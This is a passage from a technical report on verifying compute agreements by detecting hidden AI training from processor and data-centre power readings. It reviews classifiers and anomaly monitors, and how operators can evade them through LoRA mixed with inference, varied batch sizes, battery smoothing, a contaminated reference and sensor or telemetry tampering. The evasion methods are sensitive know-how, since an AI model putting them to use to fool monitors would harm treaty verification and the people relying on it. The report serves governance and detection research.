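Measuring a processor's total energy use can't rule out a lot of hidden work, but the way its power rises and falls gives some information about which program it is running. Researchers have shown this on scientific supercomputers, whose managers want to know whether users run the programs they promised to. In 2014, for example, managers caught researchers mining cryptocurrency on a machine owned by the US National Science Foundation. Copos and Peisert (2020), in *Catch Me If You Can*, measured the current entering one rack of 36 servers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory while it ran scientific test programs, and fitted a classifier to about 50 runs of each. For some programs, up to 97% of the classifier's identifications were right and it found 95% of the runs. It did much worse with programs that drew a steady current, which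 it often confused with one another.

Later work moved from scientific programs to AI. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022) gave researchers 3,430 labelled jobs from a university cluster, with readings taken throughout each job. Ansari reports that classifiers fitted to this data identified AI training with 95% accuracy. *Minos* (2026), which is meant to save electricity rather than to police computer use, grouped 18 programs by similar behaviour and used the groups to predict a program's power use with an average error of 4%.

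None of these users was trying to hide. Copos and Peisert excluded evasive users from their study, and in April 2026 Ansari found that nobody had systematically tested classifiers against deliberate disguise. An operator who wants to hide training can keep changing the program until the classifier mislabels it, so a classifier's average accuracy on undisguised jobs doesn't reliably predict how often that operator would succeed. Scher and Thiergart thought a state might be able to make training look like inference by running it about 20% slower, a slowdown they suspected it could easily tolerate.

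Three experiments in 2026 put this to the test. Two used classifiers, and the third used a record of permitted work.

### What gives training away

Inference and training both run a forward pass. A training step then runs a backward pass and an update, in which the processor changes the parameters.

Rahman and Tajdari regard the backward pass as the clue that an operator can never remove, because the operator can spread its energy use over time but can't avoid it. They are right, but a verifier who sees only power readings doesn't know how much text the processor handled. Training takes about three times as much computation per token as inference, so a verifier going by energy alone could mistake training on one million tokens for inference on three million. The argument is much stronger if the verifier can check how much inference the operator did.

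The update is easier to spot because changing billions of parameters takes little arithmetic but a lot of memory traffic. The arithmetic units are idle for most of the update, so the current drops. Gargiulo and Kulp found that this brief drop is the clearest sign of training in their recordings. The drop also has its own mix of frequencies, and the phases of a training step differ most clearly below 200 cycles per second.

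A detector has to look at how a chip's readings change over time, because a snapshot of how hard the chip is working isn't enough to tell training from other work. Rahman and Tajdari tried 286 ways of running AI models without training them on an H100, and measured how much arithmetic each did for every byte it fetched from memory. In 101 cases (35%), the figure fell within the range for training. By this measure, a language model reading a prompt was almost identical to one in training.

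### Two classifiers

Rahman and Tajdari recorded the nine on-chip readings described earlier, once a second, during 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia processor models, from a laptop chip to the B200. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, including physics simulations, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. The program was disguised in 421 of the training runs.

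The researchers cut the recordings into 30-second stretches and summarised each one in 166 statistics, such as the average power and how regularly it repeats. They then fitted a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote on the answer, to identify the stretches that contained training. It classified 98.2% of the stretches correctly. It missed 1.1% of those that contained training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others (its false-alarm rate). These figures cover nearly all the runs, including the disguised ones, but the forest could learn from other runs that used the same disguises.

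When Rahman and Tajdari left one processor model out of the examples and tested the classifier on it, accuracy was at least 99.4% in every case. But when the examples came from a single consumer model, accuracy on data-centre chips often fell below 50%. A regulator would therefore need recordings from a range of processors, though perhaps not from every model on the market.

Gargiulo and Kulp used the current coil described earlier, which gives only one signal, but a far more detailed one. They made 930 five-second recordings of undisguised work on one H200: 510 of training, 170 of inference and 250 of work unrelated to AI. The training and inference used 17 openly available language models with between 4 and 21 billion parameters. Their classifier also consists of random forests. The first classifies work as AI or not, and the second classifies AI work as training or not. Together they reached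 the 97% accuracy mentioned earlier, on language models that weren't among the examples they learned from. Answering "training" every time would have scored 55%.

These conditions were easier than those in a real data centre. The inference recordings only show models processing prompts, not generating answers, which loads the processor quite differently. Every training recording also contains at least one complete update. Scher and Thiergart estimate that one training step of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, takes about 6.2 seconds, so a five-second recording would miss the update roughly one time in five. A verifier would therefore need longer recordings for the biggest models.

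### What disguises achieve and what they cost

In each of five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari invented disguises for training that exploited the current classifier's weaknesses, then added them to the examples it learned from. This produced 20 families of disguises. Some vary the load on the processor, use less memory or imitate other programs. Others mix training with inference or divide it among the processors in a server. In the last round, the operator had a copy of the classifier and could look for disguises it would miss.

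The classifier caught a disguise every time once it had examples of it. A harder test left a whole family of disguises out of the examples. The classifier still caught at least 90% of the training in 15 of the 20 families, and at least 99.6% when the training was spread over several processors. The operator with a copy of the classifier was best at evading it. The classifier caught 87% of the training in one of that operator's two families and 43% in the other.

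The 43% case used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original model unchanged. The updates are short because they change so few parameters, and the operator hid them among large amounts of ordinary inference.

Rahman and Tajdari call the theft of the classifier a disaster scenario for governance. I expect state operators would normally have the classifier, if only because they wouldn't need to steal it.

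Rahman and Tajdari released their classifier so that others could try to defeat it, and a state could also train a similar one on its own recordings. A verifier would have to keep adding new disguises to the classifier's training examples and keep the latest version secret.

Some disguises also make the rest of the computer draw more power, which an outside meter can detect but the chip's own readings don't include. In Rahman and Tajdari's comparison with a smart plug, the rest of the computer drew 68 to 80 watts during honest AI and scientific work. Under four families of disguise it drew 180 to 230 watts, because the disguises kept the main processor busy.

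Gargiulo and Kulp tested four kinds of disguise on all 17 language models, which gave them another 680 recordings. They reported how much the disguises slowed training for four of the models.

| Disguise | Training speed lost | Caught, with no disguises among the examples | Caught, with the other three among the examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking up the parameter update | 28–56% | 100% | 100% |
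| Throttling the work | 39–42% | 74–92% | 100% |
| Mixing full training with inference | 48–56% | 80–100% | 99–100% |
| Mixing LoRA with inference | 34–69% | 30–74% | 48–88% |

The detection figures are 95% confidence ranges for the average over the 17 models. The 48–88% in the bottom row therefore shows the uncertainty for one disguise, whereas Rahman and Tajdari's 43% and 87% are the results for two different disguises.

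If the same losses applied to the earlier example of 29,000 chips, a run of 100 days would take between 139 and 326 days. A determined state might accept that delay, but it is a greater slowdown than the 20% that Scher and Thiergart considered, and three of the four disguises still failed. LoRA, the disguise that worked best, restricts which parameters the operator can change, so it suits adapting an existing model better than building a new one.

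Gargiulo and Kulp then added a rule aimed at the LoRA disguise. The update takes up only about 1% of the recording, so it hardly affects statistics computed over the full five seconds. The rule looks for the dip itself:

depth of dip = 1 − (lowest 20-millisecond average of the current / median current)

Steady work gives a dip depth near zero. The disguised LoRA recordings typically gave 0.68, which means the current briefly fell to about a third of its usual level. If the dip is deep enough and most of the signal during it is below 10 kHz, the rule changes the classification from inference to training. The frequency condition helps distinguish these dips from idle periods, when the signal also weakens but has a different mix of frequencies.

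The rule raised detection of the LoRA disguise to at least 98%. However, Gargiulo and Kulp designed the rule with this disguise in mind, so the result doesn't show how well it would detect others. The rule also caused some extra false alarms on recordings they hadn't used to set its threshold.

Both experiments left many evasion methods untested. Rahman and Tajdari wrote all their disguises in PyTorch, a standard programming framework, and didn't test custom low-level code. They used at most eight processors at a time and assumed that nobody forges the readings. Gargiulo and Kulp tested one processor and four disguises. So far, the detectors mostly catch familiar disguises, and the evidence on unfamiliar ones is mixed.

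### Learning only the permitted work

In the other approach described earlier, the verifier records permitted work and questions everything else, so it doesn't need to anticipate disguises. Kimpson tested this in November 2026 with 23.4 hours of recordings from a coil on an H200. The permitted work was a small language model processing prompts, the same model generating answers, and the processor sitting idle.

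The method has four steps:

1. Kimpson fitted a model to recordings of the permitted work alone. It was an isolation forest, which splits the recordings at random until each one stands by itself. An unusual recording takes fewer splits to separate and gets a higher score.
2. He scored a second set of permitted recordings, and set the threshold so that 95% of them fell below it.
3. During monitoring, the model scored the latest five seconds of current once every second.
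4. An alarm began when three out of five successive scores were above the threshold.

On the test day, Kimpson hid 192 episodes of training, lasting from five seconds to four minutes, among declared inference. He excluded four that the recording had cut short, and the monitor detected the other 188. The median detection delay was 3.0 seconds, excluding the 47 episodes that began while an alarm was already on.

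The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, but the processor was running inference for only 28 minutes of that time and was idle for the rest. The monitor raised no false alarms during inference, but 28 minutes is so short a test that the true rate during inference could be as high as six an hour.

In separate recordings, the model flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained training under each of five kinds of disguise. In the hardest kind, training ran alongside inference as a second program. The lowest score in the hardest run was 0.658, only slightly above the threshold of 0.629.

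Kimpson also fitted a classifier like Gargiulo and Kulp's to his own recordings, which allows a direct comparison.

| | Model of permitted work | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Examples it needs | Permitted work | Permitted work and training |
| Hidden episodes detected | 188 of 188 | 188 of 188 |
| False alarms in 28 minutes of inference | 0 | 3 |
| Response to undeclared work unrelated to AI | In alarm 99.8% of the time | No alarms |
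| What an alarm means | The work is undeclared | The work resembles training |

One method raised no false alarms in half an hour and the other raised three, which is too small a difference to choose between the classifier and the model of permitted work. The last two rows matter more. If an operator ran an undeclared physics simulation, the model of permitted work would raise an alarm and the classifier wouldn't. That alarm would be correct under an agreement that requires operators to declare everything.

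An alarm also does not prove that anyone trained a model. Kimpson's monitor flagged a run that computed updates and threw them all away. He compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which starts an investigation and may have an innocent explanation.

The classifier in the table was trained on recordings from the processor it monitored. To test classifiers trained on a different processor, Kimpson fitted two to Gargiulo and Kulp's published recordings and applied them to his own. The one trained without examples of disguises completely missed the hardest hidden run. The one trained with them caught it, but also flagged every stretch in which the permitted model was processing prompts. Differences in equipment may explain part of this, since Kimpson's version reached only 91% accuracy on the original recordings, compared with the published 97%. Still, a verifier who fits a classifier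 at one site and uses it at another should first test it on the second site's permitted work.

Kimpson's experiment was small. The language model had 168 million parameters, less than a twentieth the size of the smallest that Gargiulo and Kulp used. A real site would also serve many models under changing demand. He didn't include the LoRA disguise, on which both classifiers had performed worst, or an operator who adapts to the detector.

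### Loud and silent failure

This kind of monitor depends on its reference, the recordings of permitted work that the verifier uses to fit the model and set the threshold. Kimpson tested this dependence by spoiling the reference in several ways.

Some mistakes make the monitor raise alarms over permitted work. When Kimpson left idling out of the reference, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the processor was idle. Such a monitor is useless, but the verifier will notice the problem at once and can record the work missing from the reference.

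A silent failure is worse because the monitor misses hidden training and raises no alarms over permitted work either. Kimpson produced one by leaving idling out of the recordings used to fit the model but keeping it in those used to set the threshold. The model therefore gave idling very high scores, which raised the threshold from 0.569 to 0.786, above the scores of hidden training. The monitor then missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarms.

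An honest inspector could make that mistake, but an operator could also cause a silent failure on purpose by running some training while the verifier records the reference, which is supposed to contain permitted work. The monitor then treats training as normal. In Kimpson's tests, a small share of training in the reference could be enough to cause this, and the monitor's behaviour on permitted work did not reveal the problem.

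The verifier can test for silent failure by running a known training program and checking that the monitor flags it. The working monitor flagged all of Kimpson's test training, while the one that had failed because of the idling mistake flagged 0.17%. But ordinary training is the easiest kind to recognise. If the reference contains some training, the monitor could still flag ordinary training almost every time while missing disguised training. The test program therefore has to resemble the disguised training that the verifier wants to catch.

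It is better to keep the reference clean from the start, so the verifier needs to control the recording and make sure the processor runs nothing else. This is difficult on the operator's machine. Scher and Thiergart warn that inspectors may struggle to be confident that the code they are shown is the code running. Baker and colleagues would avoid the problem by recording on the verifier's hardware, but the reference would then have to work for a different machine, which Kimpson didn't test. He points to a similar difficulty in nuclear disarmament, where inspectors comparing a warhead with a reference warhead must first establish that the reference is genuine.

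One recording session isn't enough either. In a rough check, Kimpson built references from about four minutes of answer-writing on a single day. On average, these references flagged 11% of the rest of the same run and 29% of the same work on other days. Inspectors would have to return several times to make recordings, and again whenever the operator introduced a new kind of work.

### False alarms among 10,000 processors

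A low false-alarm rate still produces many alarms when a verifier monitors many processors. Suppose 10,000 processors are all doing permitted work, and the verifier checks each once with Rahman and Tajdari's classifier. At a false-alarm rate of 3.06%, the classifier flags about 306 of them.

Checking more often makes this worse if a single flag is enough to raise an alarm. At one check every 30 seconds, each processor goes through 120 checks an hour. If the errors are independent, the chance that an innocent processor gets through the hour without a flag is:

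(1 − 0.0306)^120 ≈ 0.024

About 9,760 of the 10,000 innocent processors would have at least one flag by the end of the hour.

A verifier can make a mediocre classifier much more reliable by counting its flags over repeated checks. A processor that isn't training would collect about four flags in an hour. One training under the hardest disguise, which the classifier flags in 43% of checks, would collect about 51. On these assumptions, a verifier that investigates only processors with 24 or more flags in an hour would almost always catch the disguised training, and its chance of investigating a given processor that isn't training would be less than one in a trillion.

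The assumptions are too generous, because a classifier tends to make the same mistake about the same program. In Kimpson's results, the borrowed classifier flagged 16.7% of the permitted inference overall by flagging all the prompt-reading and none of the answer-writing. If the 306 false alarms come from 306 processors running a program that resembles training, each of those processors will get 120 flags out of 120, and counting flags won't clear it. A disguise that works may likewise keep working all day. Correcting such systematic errors takes better examples of permitted work, because repetition only averages out random errors.

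Errors can also occur together. Across five recordings of answer-writing, Kimpson's own model wrongly flagged five of 850 stretches, each the first in its recording. So a site that restarted thousands of servers after a power cut might set off thousands of alarms within seconds. His rule of three scores out of five gives less protection than it seems to, because each five-second stretch shares four seconds with the one before it.

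His single false alarm in 8.8 hours is too little evidence for a forecast, but at that rate 10,000 processors would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could not investigate each one, so they would have to look for patterns across the site. This should suit the search for large training runs, in which thousands of processors work in step. Kimpson and colleagues have looked for that shared rhythm in the simulated power supply of a whole data centre.

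## Detecting training from a building's power supply

*Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes one of Meta's AI data centres, which has five buildings of about 30 megawatts each, with twelve main switchboards per building. Sixty meters on the switchboards would therefore cover every processor, and could be fitted without opening a server. Metering each processor separately would take 83,000 current coils.

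Power readings taken at a building's supply are harder to interpret than readings taken near the processors. Each switchboard at Meta's site feeds well over a thousand processors, along with network equipment, storage and cooling. The meter picks up little of the fast ripple in each chip's power draw, but it does pick up the regular rise and fall in power during training.

### Why the power rises and falls

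When thousands of processors train one model, each works through its own share of the data, then they all exchange results before the next step begins. They draw much more power while calculating than while exchanging results. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a run on 50,000 processors might draw 35 megawatts during calculation and 7 megawatts during the exchange.

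A building meter can register this because the processors change their power at the same moment. Suppose that 10,000 processors each vary by 200 watts:

in step: 10,000 × 200 watts = 2 megawatts

independently: √10,000 × 200 watts = 20 kilowatts

Synchronised variations in the chips' power draw add up, while independent ones mostly cancel out. The training cadence therefore stands out more in larger runs, which helps a verifier looking for them. Kimpson and colleagues found that the cadence changed the power draw of one A100 by only a few watts out of about 370, because a single chip has no results to exchange with others.

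The pace of training steps also drifts. Every step has to wait for the slowest processor, so one overheated chip or congested network link slows the whole run. Such faults can cut the speed by tens of percent for tens of seconds to hours. Temperature changes alone shift the speed by 1–2% over a day.

### Following a moving line

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* uses a simulated building because Kimpson and colleagues had no recordings from a real one. One large job accounts for 90% of the building's peak AI load, and eight small training and fine-tuning jobs share the rest. The large job is either hidden training or declared inference, and the detector has to determine which from five minutes of power readings. The method comes from passive sonar and gravitational-wave searches, which also look for a faint tone whose frequency wanders.

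1. The detector cuts the five-minute trace into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds.
2. For each frame it computes a spectrum, which gives the strength of the power variation at each frequency. It uses 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 hertz (cycles per second).
3. It divides each strength by the median for that frame and takes the natural logarithm. A frequency of median strength scores 0, and one about 2.7 times as strong scores 1.
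4. It picks one frequency in each frame, which together form a path through the spectra. The path earns the scores of its frequencies and loses one point for every step it moves up or down the list of 23 between frames.
5. It finds the path with the highest total and compares the average with a threshold:

score = (sum of frequency scores − number of steps moved) / number of frames

The penalty keeps the path from jumping to whichever frequency is strongest in each frame. The path can still follow a real cadence as it drifts, because a strong line adds more to the path's score than the moves subtract. There are 23^36 possible paths, but the detector doesn't have to try them all, because at each frame it keeps only the best path to each frequency.

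Every trace has a best path, even a trace of pure noise. Kimpson and colleagues set a score threshold that 1% of simulated traces without the large training run would exceed. In one example, the best path through a trace of inference scored 0.73, below the threshold of about 0.91.

A simpler test averages the spectrum over the whole trace and looks for one tall peak. It caught 98% of training runs with a steady cadence, 59% when the cadence typically drifted by 0.1 hertz, and only 23% at 0.4 hertz. Drift spreads the signal's strength over many frequencies, so no single peak stands out. The path-following detector caught every run at both drifts and 96% at a drift of 1.5 hertz, which is wider than the whole range it searches.

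### The meter it needs

The detector works with a meter that takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second. Averaging over a longer time flattens the cadence. If f is the frequency of the cadence and τ (tau) is the averaging time in seconds, the share of the swing that remains is:

|sin(π f τ) / (π f τ)|

If power draw rises and falls once a second, averaging each reading over half a second leaves 64% of the swing. Averaging over a full second removes the swing entirely, because each reading covers one complete rise and fall. In the simulation, going from half-second to full-second averaging reduced detection from 94% to 32%, even with 20 readings a second. Taking only one reading a second reduced detection to 33%.

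The minimum of two readings a second relies on aliasing, in which a frequency too fast for the meter to follow appears as a slower one. At that rate the limit is one hertz, so a cadence of 1.2 hertz appears as a line at 0.8 hertz, where the detector can still find it. But some meters have a sharp filter that removes frequencies above their limit, and such a meter would need about 3.4 readings a second. A treaty could reasonably require ten, since at two bytes per reading that produces less than two megabytes a day.

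The detector needs 1,800 readings every 15 minutes, but a billing meter that records 15-minute averages produces only one. The operator's own monitoring may also be too slow. Ardestani and colleagues report that Meta's system polls its most critical electrical equipment every three seconds at best. The verifier would therefore have to install a faster meter, though grid companies may install similar ones for their own reasons. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees the reliability of the continent's grid, has issued a guideline on large loads such as data centres. It recommends that owners of transmission lines use high-speed devices that can detect oscillations, according to Morgan Lewis' *NERC Reliability Guideline Signals Expanded Focus on Reliability Effects from Large Load* (2026).

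### What it costs to hide the cadence

Kimpson and colleagues then assumed an operator who knows the detector, its threshold and the meter, and who changes the training schedule to avoid detection. They simulated eight kinds of concealment at a total of 46 settings. The detector caught at least 95% of the five-minute windows at 43 of these settings. Moving the cadence to another frequency within the searched range and softening the rise and fall both failed to hide the training. Inserting random pauses hid at most 24% of the windows, and training then took 159% longer.

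Only extreme variation in the work per step hid more than that. In each training step, the processors work through several small batches of data and then update the model once. An honest run in these tests used eight batches per step. The operator instead uses one or two batches in some steps and dozens in others, so the time between updates keeps changing. The processors never sit idle, so they handle as much data per hour as in an honest run.

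The operator pays for this because very large steps are inefficient. Kimpson and colleagues use a standard model of the progress that one step makes, where B is the number of batches in the step and N depends on how much the batches differ from one another:

progress = B / (B + N)

They measured N at about 14. A step of 8 batches then makes 0.36 units of progress and a step of 64 makes 0.82, so eight times the data yields only 2.3 times the progress. To measure the total loss, they trained a language model of 30 million parameters with two versions of the method:

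| | Average step grows from 8 to 25 batches | Average step stays at 8 batches |
|---|---|---|
| Five-minute windows hidden | 55% | 73% |
| Runs caught within an hour | 68% | 44% |
| Runs caught within six hours | 100% | 75% |
| Runs caught within a day | 100% | 87% |
| Extra computing to reach the same result | 267% | 93% |

An operator would choose the version on the right, which hides more and needs less extra computing. Adjusting the other training settings to suit that version reduced the extra computing to 81%.

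These penalties may not apply to a leading model, which could be many thousands of times larger. If N were 1,000 and an ordinary step still had 8 batches, a step of 64 would make 7.6 times the progress with eight times the data, so the operator would lose very little. The penalty is large only if ordinary steps are already big enough that adding more data brings diminishing returns.

### Adding up the evidence over a day

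As with single processors, one flag can't be enough for an alarm. With 288 five-minute windows in a day and 1% false alarms, an innocent building would have about a 94% chance of at least one flag every day. Kimpson and colleagues avoid this by combining the windows:

1. They compare each window's score with the scores of 5,000 simulated windows that contain no large training run. The fraction scoring at least as high is called p.
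2. They turn p into a factor, 1 / (2√p).
3. They start at 1, multiply by each new factor, and raise an alarm when the product passes 1,000.

An average window, with p = 0.5, multiplies the total by 0.71, which is weak evidence of innocence. A window in the top 1% multiplies it by 5, and one that ranks above all 5,000 multiplies it by about 35. Two windows of this last kind at the start are enough to raise an alarm, so an operator who doesn't try to hide could be caught within ten minutes.

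If a building has no hidden training, the factors average 1, so their product does not tend to grow. A theorem by Jean Ville implies that the chance of the product ever reaching 1,000 is at most one in 1,000, however long the verifier monitors the building. In 2,000 simulated days without hidden training, the test raised three false alarms, which is consistent with that limit. The guarantee requires the errors in different windows to be independent. A pump with a regular cycle could break this assumption by pushing up the score in every window for weeks.

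The 87% in the table also overstates the verifier's chances because it averages over 200 runs whose cadences Kimpson and colleagues drew at random from between 0.5 and 1.5 hertz. Runs between about 0.9 and 1.3 hertz were much harder to catch, and the detector flagged only 1–7% of their windows. If the 26 runs that went undetected all day were all in that range, the detector missed roughly a third of the runs there. An operator who knows the detector would choose a cadence in that range. Monitoring for longer wouldn't help much, because the evidence wasn't growing in 25 of the 26 undetected runs.

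Adding up the evidence from all paths, instead of using only the best one, recovers some of the lost detections. For the version on the right of the table, detection rose from 28% to 36% of windows.

### Other loads with a rhythm

The detector looks for a rhythm in the power, but other workloads can produce one too. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that train no model, including a scientific program with a repeating cycle, inference requests that arrive in regular waves, and a hardware controller that keeps adjusting the power. They tested these on three classifiers that are more elaborate than the detector and use several features of the power trace. Each classifier flagged each load as training at least 97% of the time. Even a better algorithm can't distinguish training from another load if their power traces are the same.

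Power measurements suggest that inference can be more regular than the simulation assumed. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-PowerTrace*, released readings from 1,788 fine-tuning runs and 405 inference runs on Nvidia processors, taken ten times a second. When a server handled a fixed number of requests at once, the requests tended to start and finish together, and then the next group began. Power rose each time the processors read a new group of prompts. The cycle lasts about as long as one request, so two-second requests would produce a 0.5 hertz rhythm, well inside the range the detector searches.

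The simulated inference had no such rhythm, and Kimpson and colleagues had not checked it against measurements. The actual false-alarm rate could therefore be well above 1% at a site that processes documents in bulk. At a site that answers requests from the public, the requests would vary in length, making the rhythm less regular, and the power swings of separate servers would partly cancel out.

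A verifier could list the regular power fluctuations at each site that don't come from training and ignore them, as gravitational-wave researchers do with interference from their own equipment. Compiling the list requires access to the site's hardware. An operator who learned which frequencies were listed could adjust a training run to match one of them. The list wouldn't help at a site where some training is legal, because the detector can't distinguish a permitted run from a forbidden one or measure the size of either.

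### Slow steps and missing measurements

Kimpson and colleagues' simulation assumed that power drops by about 30% each time processors exchange data. Jensen and colleagues report drops of about 80% on Nvidia's H100, which would make real training easier to detect. But Ardestani and colleagues attribute the power swings at Meta to periods when processors exchange data without calculating. Developers already try to do both at once to save time, and the swings shrink as they succeed.

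The detector's frequency range is a bigger problem. According to *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026), steps in large training runs take one to ten seconds, or a cadence of 0.1 to 1 hertz. The detector's range starts at 0.3 hertz, so the cadence of steps longer than about 3.3 seconds falls below it. Scher and Thiergart's estimate of 6.2 seconds per step for Llama 3.1 405B corresponds to 0.16 hertz. Jensen and colleagues tested their equipment with a trace they based on a published industry recording, and the largest drops in that trace came about 22 seconds apart.

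Slow steps might still be detectable. A cycle with abrupt changes also produces weaker lines at multiples of its frequency, and some of these would fall within the range. The verifier can also search lower frequencies by using longer frames, since a 16-second frame is too short to hold a 22-second cycle. Kimpson and colleagues argue that operators who deliberately slow the cadence have to use larger steps, which makes learning less efficient. That argument doesn't apply to a model so big that its steps are slow anyway. Until someone tests the detector on slow steps, its 96% result shouldn't be assumed to apply to the largest runs, which a treaty's verifiers would most want to find.

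Developers can also train asynchronously, letting processors continue without waiting for one another. Kimpson and colleagues left this kind of training out of their main tests. In a side experiment, they simulated a run with a loose, drifting rhythm, and their three classifiers detected 47%, 59% and 100% of the traces.

Companies don't share power recordings of whole buildings. Wang and colleagues recorded at most four processors at a time and plan to add larger systems. Their readings are frequent enough for the detector, so researchers could already use them to check how often the detector mistakes real inference for training, at least on a single server.

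### Smoothing the load

An operator can smooth the power before it reaches the meter, which hides the cadence without changing the training schedule. Operators have legitimate reasons to do this, because large swings can damage equipment on the grid. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2019 disturbance in which a 0.25 hertz oscillation damaged generators hundreds of miles away. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan* (2026) reports that it issued an alert after observing "significant oscillations that occur in seconds", and NERC's *Level 3 Alert* (2026) names AI training among the loads that utilities had not handled adequately.

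Companies are already trying to steady the power draw of AI training. In *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (2025), Choukse and colleagues from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia tested several ways to do this on real hardware and in a simulator. Nvidia builds smoothing into its GB200 processors, which can limit how quickly their power changes and keep it above a set minimum.

Meta uses software that gives the processors meaningless arithmetic to do whenever the real work pauses. Ardestani and colleagues report that it removed the training pulses completely on a cluster spanning the whole site and slowed the work by less than 3%. This is hard to reconcile with the simulation, in which the detector caught every run that filled its pauses with other work. The simulated building also contained eight smaller training and fine-tuning jobs, and the detector may have picked up their rhythms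 once the main job's power draw became steady. Alternatively, a faint cadence may have remained at Meta that was too small to notice on a graph but strong enough for the detector. Running the detector on Meta's data would show which explanation is right.

Batteries can smooth the load without wasting energy on meaningless work. Jensen and colleagues built a unit that sits between a rack and the rest of the building. Its battery charges when the processors draw less power and discharges when they draw more, so a sudden change in the rack's load is spread over 30 seconds or more. Every meter further up the supply records only this slower change.

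*Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) describes a 10-kilowatt prototype whose parts cost $3,500. At that price, the 40-megawatt cluster in the earlier example would need about $14 million in parts. Its 29,000 chips would cost about $870 million at $30,000 each, so the batteries would add less than 2%, not counting installation and wear. Hiding training by varying the steps takes nearly twice the computing. Hiding is therefore expensive only if the verifier can rule out smoothing or measure the power before it is smoothed.

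Weak smoothing doesn't hide a run. In Kimpson and colleagues' simulation, a filter that removed half of the swing near the cadence barely affected detection. A filter that removed at least 90% of it, centred between 1.0 and 1.2 hertz, cut detection to between 45% and 63%. They didn't simulate a battery large enough to flatten the load entirely, because no building meter could then detect the cadence.

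As a remedy, they suggest putting a meter between the battery and the processors, or on the battery itself. A battery that cancels the cadence has to charge and discharge in the same rhythm, so its current reveals the training. Metering is easy if one large battery serves the building. If the batteries are in the racks, the verifier at Meta's site would need meters in about 2,300 racks instead of on 60 switchboards, and would lose most of the convenience of measuring the building.

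Moving the meter doesn't help against Meta's software, because the extra arithmetic runs on the same processors as the training. An agreement could require operators to declare such software and, with the grid company's consent, switch it off during inspections. Otherwise, the verifier would have to go back to measuring individual processors.

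## Faked readings and physical tampering

A verifier's power meter is always on the operator's premises, and its readings pass through several pieces of equipment before leaving the site. Researchers tested the detectors for single processors and whole buildings on readings that nobody had tried to fake. An operator with something to hide might find it easier to change the readings than to disguise the computation.

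A power reading on an Nvidia card starts at a shunt, a small resistor that carries the supply current. A monitoring chip measures the voltage across it, and the result goes to Nvidia's driver, which runs on the operator's computer. Another program on that computer gets the reading from the driver and sends it to the verifier. An outside meter bypasses the driver, but the operator can still reach its coil, casing and network cable.

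| Link | What an operator could do | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Make it register less current than flows | Comparison with an independent meter |
| Software that reads the sensor | Invent readings or replay old ones | Signing inside the chip, with a protected path from the sensor |
| Signing key | Copy it and sign false readings elsewhere | A key that never leaves the device, and an enclosure that erases it |
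| Transmission | Alter, delay or withhold reports | Signature checks, deadlines, and treating silence as full-speed work |
| Outside meter | Open it, move the coil or route power around it | Seals, cameras and inspection of the cables |

An operator can also leave the readings alone and contaminate the recordings of permitted work with which the verifier compares them.

### How accurate the sensors are

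A verifier needs to know a sensor's ordinary errors before treating a discrepancy as fraud. In *Part-time Power Measurements*, Yang, Adámek and Armour tested more than 70 Nvidia processors and compared some of them with an external meter. Nvidia's documentation claimed accuracy to within 5 watts, but the researchers found that the error grew with the power and was mostly within 5%, or 35 watts on a 700-watt processor. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites Nvidia documentation that also suggests 5%.

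These errors vary from card to card, so they partly cancel out across a large cluster. An operator could give undeclared work to the cards that read low, but the gain would be small. A thousand cards that each read 5% low at 700 watts would hide 35 kilowatts in total, enough to run 50 more cards.

Each card's own error is much steadier. When Yang and his co-authors plotted the reported power of one card against its actual power, the points lay almost exactly on a straight line. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) reports similarly straight lines for two other Nvidia cards. It also reports that when six processor models repeated the same work after long gaps, their average power typically varied by 0.2% to 1.7%, depending on the model.

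Rahman and Tajdari's comparison with a smart plug, which produced 13,571 pairs of readings, gave another straight line once they excluded the disguises that kept the rest of the computer busy:

wall power ≈ 0.97 × reported power + 76 watts

The 76 watts went to the rest of the computer. A verifier could fit a line like this for every device before the operator takes charge of it, and then watch for changes. A 5% change in one card's line would need an explanation, even though a 5% difference between two cards is normal.

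Errors in timing are harder to correct. The A100's sensor averages power over only 25 of every 100 milliseconds. When Yang and his co-authors ran a load that switched on and off in a 100-millisecond cycle, their energy estimates had a standard deviation of up to 30%. Adding short delays, so that the sensor caught different parts of the cycle, reduced this to below 5%. The H100's "instant" reading has the same gaps, and its default reading is an average over one second, which hides brief changes in power. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) therefore uses the chip's running energy total for short tasks.

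An operator might try to hide work by timing it to fall between the sensor's samples, although Yang and his co-authors found no way for a user to control when the sampling starts. An outside meter that measures continuously would reveal the energy the sensor missed.

### Invented and replayed readings

The operator's software can answer a request for telemetry with invented numbers, or with a recording of an earlier, permitted job. A recording is harder to recognise because it has the small irregularities of a real reading. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues point out in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) that anyone with full control of the host computer can reset, forge or suppress a chip's counters.

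Signing readings inside the chip prevents faked readings only if the protection begins at the sensor. The verifier's random number proves that the chip signed a message recently, but the sensor may have taken the reading much earlier. If readings are stored in memory that the operator can change before they are signed, the operator could get the chip to sign an old one. The protected part of the chip therefore needs to give each reading a timestamp or serial number.

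A signature doesn't reveal an altered shunt. Overclockers already alter the shunts on graphics cards to get around the power limit and run the cards beyond their rated power.

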